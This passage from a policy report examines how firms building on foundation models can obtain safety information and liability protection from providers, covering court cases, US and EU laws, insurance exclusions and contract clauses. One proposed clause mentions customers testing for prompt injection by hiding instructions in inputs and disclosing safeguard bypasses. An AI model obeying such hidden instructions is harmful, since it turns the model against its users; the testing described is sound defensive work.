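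Air Canada said it would comply with the ruling, which ended the matter. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the tribunal heard nothing about who had supplied the chatbot's technology. The supplier's identity made no difference to the customer's claim. A firm in the airline's position would have to pay the customer, then look for a promise its supplier had broken in order to recover the money.

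In Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley alleges that the software vendor's screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In January 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his first complaint, which treated Workday as an employment agency. According to Proskauer, the court accepted a different theory in July, that Workday could be the employers' agent because they had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. Seyfarth quotes the court's view that the software was allegedly "participating in the decision-making process", rather than mechanically applying employers' criteria.

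Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports that the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but kept those based on unequal outcomes. In June 2026 the judge also refused to dismiss claims under California law. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* attributes this to Workday's headquarters being in the state.

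No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November. In them, Workday opposed class actions that could cover millions of applicants and asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also argues that, for most of the group, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

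The dispute shows how much the claims depend on records. Workday points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained do not include it. The ranking company's logs would show which applicants the tool had scored, and that could defeat some claims and prove others.

An applicant would find it harder to apply the agency theory to a model provider. The employer knowingly hands part of its hiring to the ranking company, but may not know which model the tool uses. The applicant would have to show that the ranking company had passed some of that work on to the provider. The provider would answer that it only followed the ranking company's instructions.

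Garcia v. Character Technologies came closest to testing a model supplier's liability. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, died by suicide in 2024. She also sued Google, where the app's founders had previously worked on similar models. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker, based on allegations that included its substantial role in integrating its models into the app.

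The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so the case will not establish whether Google was liable. Its facts were also unusual. A provider that only sells API access plays no part in designing its customers' products, so someone injured by one of those products would probably need to show that the model itself was defective.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill proposed by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would also regulate the contracts. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so unlike the EU directive, it could cover a rejected applicant.

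Under the bill's broad definitions, the ranking company would probably be both a deployer of the foundation model and the developer of its own tool. As a deployer, it would be liable for the model's faults if it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it, or if the developer could not be made to answer for the harm. A use that the developer intended would count as neither modification nor misuse, so usage policies would take on new importance. Anthropic expressly allows candidate ranking with human review, while OpenAI's ban on profiling would leave room to argue misuse.

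Section 201 would prohibit, and make unenforceable, any term in a developer's contract with a deployer that waives a right, rules out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability for harm that the bill covers. The ban would most obviously apply to compulsory arbitration clauses. A cap of twelve months' fees could be challenged, but the bill does not define "unreasonably", so courts would have to decide whether $60,000 was enough. An indemnity is harder to classify because it leaves the developer liable to the victim but makes the customer reimburse the developer.

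The ranking company might struggle to use these rights. The section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, although the bill is meant to address harm to businesses as well as consumers. In Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority (2012), the US Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute to mean a human being. The company could still raise section 201 as a defence if a provider tried to enforce a forbidden term.

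The rules on reimbursement have a similar weakness. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the bill as letting a deployer recover the developer's share of the damages. But the bill gives this right to deployers held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. A deployer's right to reimbursement would therefore be clearest when it was least likely to collect the money. A deployer would do better to use the rule that requires a court to dismiss it from the case if a solvent developer is present and the deployer has not modified or misused the product.

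The bill would make developers liable for failing to warn about risks they knew of or should have foreseen, if a reasonable warning could have reduced the harm. A provider that had found an age bias would therefore have a good reason to publish it, although the bill would not give downstream firms a right to see test results.

The bill has been in committee since its introduction on 29 September 2025, according to BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so someone else would have to join Hawley in reviving it.

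Members of Congress are still proposing AI liability bills. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

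### What insurers exclude

A small company would normally rely on insurance for a claim it could neither limit nor pass on, but insurance is becoming less reliable for this. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third is for policies that cover products after they leave the seller.

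The definition of generative AI covers models that learn from data to create content or responses, so it would include a symptom checker built on a foundation model. Under the broadest exclusion, the company's general liability policy would not pay for the patient's injury.

General liability insurance seldom covers discrimination in hiring, so the ranking company has to check its professional liability insurance instead, which covers mistakes in a firm's services. For this type of policy and others, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion of almost any claim connected with the use, development or deployment of AI. Insurers do not have to use any of these exclusions, and some, including Munich Re and firms at Lloyd's of London, sell policies specifically for AI failures. A company should reread its policy at each renewal, since an insurer can add an exclusion on a single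 page.

A €300,000 judgment might bankrupt an uninsured company with 40 employees. Under the EU directive, the injured patient could then collect the whole amount from the model provider, if the model was a defective component. The provider's liability cap would not limit the patient's claim, and an indemnity from a bankrupt customer would be worth very little, so the provider would have spent much less by telling the company about the two drugs.

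## Negotiated contracts, model clauses and terms required by law

Compensation comes too late to prevent harm, so a downstream firm also needs to get information about the model in advance. It can try to negotiate for this information, but the strongest precedents for securing it are laws that require contracts to include certain terms.

### What customers can negotiate

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) urged firms that deploy models to demand more disclosure when they choose a model and negotiate the contract. The ranking company has little leverage alone, but forty recruitment software companies could ask for the same clause through a trade association. Under the European Commission's competition guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause problems if the members together hold no more than 15% of both the market where they buy and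 the market where they sell.

Little is public about the terms the largest customers obtain. OpenAI's contract for US agencies, which drops the customer's indemnity and promises some refunds, is the fullest public example. When OpenAI cut off Cursor, it revealed that their contract set a maximum notice period. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft, a major investor, would keep rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but they did not publish the contract. These examples do not show whether any customer has a right to see the results of bias tests.

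Even a very large customer can fail to negotiate the terms it wants. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the result a "very public breakup". The dispute was over permitted uses. A customer that asks for test results may meet less resistance, because the provider would not have to give up a principle.

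For the same reason, the ranking company would do better to ask for information than for a higher liability cap. A promise to send an email costs the provider much less than a promise to pay $2 million. The company should ask before signing or renewing, and try to get the promise written into the order form.

### How the GDPR changed every provider's contract

The GDPR gave small customers terms they could not have negotiated. Article 28 lists what a contract for processing personal data must contain. The processor has to follow documented instructions, keep the data secure, get authorisation for subcontractors, help the customer meet its own duties, delete or return the data when the service ends, and allow audits. The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced had required contract terms only on instructions and security. Regulators can fine either party for breaking Article 28.

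Model providers offer standard data protection addenda. Anthropic and OpenAI incorporate theirs into their business terms, and Google and Microsoft attach theirs to their cloud contracts. A company with 40 employees therefore gets most of the data protection terms that a bank gets, without hiring a lawyer.

EU law requires that customers have a chance to object to a new subcontractor that would process their data, and OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) gives them 30 days to do so. If the parties cannot resolve the objection, the customer may leave and get back its prepaid fees for the remaining period. EU law does not require a chance to object when a model gets worse. If OpenAI materially reduces what its services can do, the May 2025 agreement gives the customer five business days to decide whether to leave and promises no refund.

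The addendum also has weaknesses that a law on safety information could avoid. OpenAI allows one audit a year, at the customer's expense, and only to check how it handles personal data. Where the law permits, it may provide a summary of its own audit reports instead. It promises to report data breaches but not by a fixed deadline, because the GDPR sets none for processors. If a law doesn't set the deadline and allocate the cost, the provider will normally decide both in its own favour.

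### What banks can require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, goes further. Article 30 requires every contract for technology services to include help after an incident, either free or at a price fixed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include several other terms, most of which have a clear equivalent for foundation models:

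| What DORA requires in the contract | Equivalent for a foundation model |
|---|---|
| Help after an incident | Help finding out why scores have become biased |
| Precise performance targets | Error rates by language and age group |
| Notice of developments that could materially affect the service | Notice of changes to the model |
| Access, inspection and audit by the bank and its regulator | Test results, and access for testing |
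| A transition period when the contract ends | Time to test a new model before the old one disappears |

Google and Microsoft had sold cloud services to banks for years and adapted their financial-services terms to DORA. In November 2025, EU financial supervisors put both companies' cloud businesses on a list of 19 critical technology suppliers that they oversee directly. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. Neither OpenAI's May 2025 agreement nor Anthropic's main terms include the inspection rights that DORA requires for critical functions. A bank that wants to use their models for such a function has to negotiate extra terms or buy access through a cloud company that already offers those terms.

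DORA does not help the ranking company obtain information, because the company is not a financial firm. But if a bank bought the tool for its own recruitment, the company would have to promise the bank help after an incident under DORA, even though its model provider had made it no similar promise.

Both laws suggest that providers will accept mandatory terms when they can write them once and offer them to many customers. Safety information is harder to standardise than data protection because it depends more on each customer's product. A law could address this by requiring providers to share the safety information they already have, such as test results, confirmed faults and planned changes, without making them investigate every customer's product.

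### The EU's model clauses for public buyers

Public authorities in the EU can use a contract template that is far more demanding than the providers' standard terms. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* dates the first draft to September 2023 and the current version to 5 March 2025. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page has a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses are voluntary and do not represent the Commission's official position.

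The full version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), includes these terms on information and audit:

| Article | What the supplier must give the public buyer |
|---|---|
| 2: Risk management | Records of the risks, measures and tests at delivery, and updates without delay |
| 4: Documentation | Enough detail for the buyer or an outsider to check compliance, with updates after substantial changes |
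| 5: Logs | All logs under its control at the end of the contract; live access is optional |
| 10: Quality management | The latest documents on request |
| 12: Fundamental rights (optional) | Help with the buyer's assessment |
| 13: Corrective action | Immediate correction if the system may not comply, and notice to the buyer |
| 14: Explanations (optional) | The information needed to explain a decision to the person affected |
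| 20: Audit | All information needed to show compliance, interviews with staff and access to its premises |

If a city council bought the ranking tool on these terms, it could audit the company once a year and after any substantial modification. It could set a deadline for fixing any defects and publish the conclusions. The council would pay the auditor, and it would also pay a reasonable fee for the company's time unless the audit found that the company had broken the clauses. This shares the cost more fairly than making the customer pay whatever the result.

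The council would also learn about the company's dependence on its model provider, because the technical documentation has to describe any pre-trained system from another firm, including the "licencing or other contractual arrangements" for it. A careful official would see that the provider had not promised to disclose known faults.

However, the clauses bind only the ranking company. Under Article 3, it would promise that the data used to develop the tool, including training data, are relevant and sufficiently representative. According to a drafting note, the article assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data. The company has never seen the model's training data, so it should limit this promise to its own test CVs before signing. Article 13 causes a similar problem, because the company cannot repair the model. It could only change its instructions, switch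 models or send the affected CVs to a recruiter.

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the update to the clauses for barely changing their content. His main example is Article 8, on accuracy, which leaves the required level to an annex that contains only an instruction to describe it. A council with no AI specialists would therefore have to decide for itself how many misranked CVs to accept.

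### The missing model terms for suppliers

The contract between the ranking company and its model provider needs a different template. Article 25(4) of the AI Act lets the AI Office recommend voluntary terms for such contracts. These terms are meant to make cooperation along the value chain easier, according to the European Commission's *Recital 90* page. As of November 2026, the AI Office had not published any.

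Schnurr suggests the terms should match each high-risk duty to the information it requires and the best way of sharing it. They could build on the Code of Practice's documentation form, and should specify what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide the information. He also argues that each firm should deal only with its direct supplier, which would ask its own supplier. If the ranking company used Claude through DataRobot and Amazon, it would need one agreement instead of three. But a warning from Anthropic would reach the company only if both Amazon and DataRobot passed it on. If each took five working days, the company would get the warning two weeks late.

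Voluntary terms would also do little for a company whose provider refused to use them. Schnurr acknowledges that unequal power and information can keep firms from reaching agreement, and that voluntary cooperation may break down in a serious incident, when it is most needed.

Firms can adapt private templates. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), written by a group of technology lawyers, covers third-party suppliers, complaints, suspension and termination. It predates the 2026 amendment to Article 25, so a firm would have to update it.

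### What US agencies must ask for

The US government sets similar terms as a buyer. An executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memorandum M-26-04 from the White House budget office, implements the order. At a minimum, agencies have to ask vendors for:

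- the usage policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report bad outputs.

They can also ask for more, including evaluation results and details of changes other companies have made to the model. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* records that the memorandum has been in force since 11 March 2026 and will expire on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

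Many federal contractors resell or build on other companies' models, so they have to go to the developers for the information that OMB requires them to disclose. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) advises them to write OMB's documentation requirements into their contracts with developers.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the government, has gone further with a clause on language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors have seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less accurate. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend use of the model at any time.

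The GSA clause also overrides any click-through terms that conflict with it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours and impose the clause on subcontractors that develop or operate the model and handle government data.

If the ranking company sold its tool to a federal agency, its model provider would probably count as such a subcontractor, because it would receive the applicants' CVs. The company would then have to get the provider to accept the clause. The company would also have to report harmful changes within seven days, which it could do only if the provider disclosed them or the company's own tests found them.

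Two contractor trade associations objected to an earlier draft. CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) said it departed from common commercial practice, and PSC (2026) called the duties to pass on the terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) warned that small firms might struggle to report changes in commercial models that developers update often.

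Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supports testing models for bias but objects that nobody knows what the clause means by "unsolicited ideological content" (quoted in Will's *‘Hallelujah’*, 2026). Officials could use such a vague phrase to punish a vendor for answers they dislike. A safety clause should therefore name what it covers, such as differences in scores between age groups.

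The GSA clause may still help private customers. Once a provider has set up a process to detect and report harmful changes for federal agencies, it could send the same notice to its other customers at little extra cost.

### Five terms for the ranking company

The ranking company could ask for five terms that would cover most of its needs. They apply to information the provider already has or can easily obtain, so the provider would not have to investigate hiring.

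**Notice of changes**

> We will email you at least 30 days before we change the model or its filters in a way we expect to materially affect its outputs. If we have to act sooner for legal or security reasons, we will email you within three days of the change.

The provider would object that it cannot know what is material to thousands of different products, but it could measure the change on its own tests and report any result that moves by more than an agreed amount. Those tests would miss some changes that matter only to recruiters, so the company would still have to monitor its scores.

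**Notice of known faults and incidents**

> If we have good reason to believe that the model treats a group of people worse, or fails in another way that could cause harm, we will tell you within seven days. You may pass this warning on to your customers.

Here the provider would mainly fear that applicants' lawyers might quote the warning. The contract could state that a warning is not an admission of fault, but that would not bind the applicants. The risk is somewhat smaller in US federal courts, which generally do not accept a later safety measure as proof of earlier negligence. The provider could also argue that attackers might exploit the details of a security weakness. The clause could let it withhold those details until it had fixed the weakness, as long as it warned customers that the weakness existed.

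**Evaluation results on request**

> Within 14 days of a request, we will give you any results we hold on the topic you name, broken down by language and group of people where we have those figures. If we withhold relevant results, we will tell you so.

A provider could reasonably object to the cost of answering each customer separately, but it could reduce that cost by sharing answers to common questions. If 2,000 customers each made two requests a year, and each request took three hours at $100 an hour, the provider would spend $1.2 million a year. Many customers would ask the same things, so the provider could instead spend 30 hours on a thorough answer to each of the 40 most common questions and share the answers with every customer. At the same hourly rate, this would cost $120,000. To protect trade secrets, the provider could disclose test results without the test questions or the training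 methods.

**A stable version**

> We will keep the version named in your order form available for 12 months without changing how it behaves. We will then keep it available alongside its replacement for another 90 days.

Keeping an old model available takes up computing capacity, and the provider may need to fix a dangerous fault before the year ends. The ranking company could pay extra for the capacity and accept urgent fixes with notice. Requiring an overlap has some precedent. *GSA Pushes Proposed AI Clause to Refresh #32* (Hagan, 2026) describes an early draft of the GSA clause that required old and new models to overlap for 15 or 30 days, though the ranking company would need longer to retest its tool.

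**Permission to test**

> You may test your own product for accuracy, bias and resistance to attack, including by hiding instructions in your own inputs. You may share the results with your customers and with regulators. If you find a way to bypass our safeguards, you will give us 30 days to fix it before you publish it.

A provider worried that attackers would pose as testers could require customers to register their testing accounts and limit the permission to test to customers' own products. This term would place almost no burden on the provider, so it is a good one to ask for first.

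The company also needs a practical remedy if the provider breaks these promises. It would struggle to prove how much a late warning had cost it, and the liability cap would limit any damages. A right to end the contract without paying the rest of its minimum commitment, and to recover unused fees, would be easier to enforce.

### Who can use each remedy

The remedies differ most in whether they help before or after harm occurs:

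| Remedy | Who can use it | When | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Mainly large customers | Before signing or at renewal | Whatever the provider will accept |
| GDPR addendum | Customers that send personal data | Now | Breach notices and audits, but nothing on accuracy |
| DORA terms | Banks and other financial firms | Now | Audits, incident help and notice of problems |
| Request under Article 53 | Firms that build on a model | Now | Documentation, with exceptions for trade secrets |
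| GSA clause | US federal agencies | Now | Notice of harmful changes, and a right to test |
| EU model clauses | Public buyers | When they buy | Records and audits from the seller, but not from the model provider |
| Colorado's disclosure rules | Deployers | From January 2027 | Known risks and notice of updates from the tool's developer |
| Agreement under Article 25(4) | Providers of high-risk systems | From December 2027 | The information and access they need to comply |
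| Challenging an unfair term | Firms that have lost money | After the loss | Possibly more compensation |
| Product liability | People who have suffered covered harm | After the harm | Compensation, and sometimes the provider's test results |

The ranking company can start with a request under Article 53, which takes only an email. It can include its questions about older applicants and ask for permission to test at the same time. If the provider refuses, the company can still choose another model before building its product around this one.

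From December 2027, Article 25(4) could give small firms much of what banks already get under DORA. Unlike DORA, it does not list the terms the contract must contain, so providers could make only narrow promises, as OpenAI did with audits under the GDPR. If the AI Office published model terms that set deadlines and specified the kinds of information to be provided, the ranking company could at least show its provider and a regulator what a reasonable agreement looks like.
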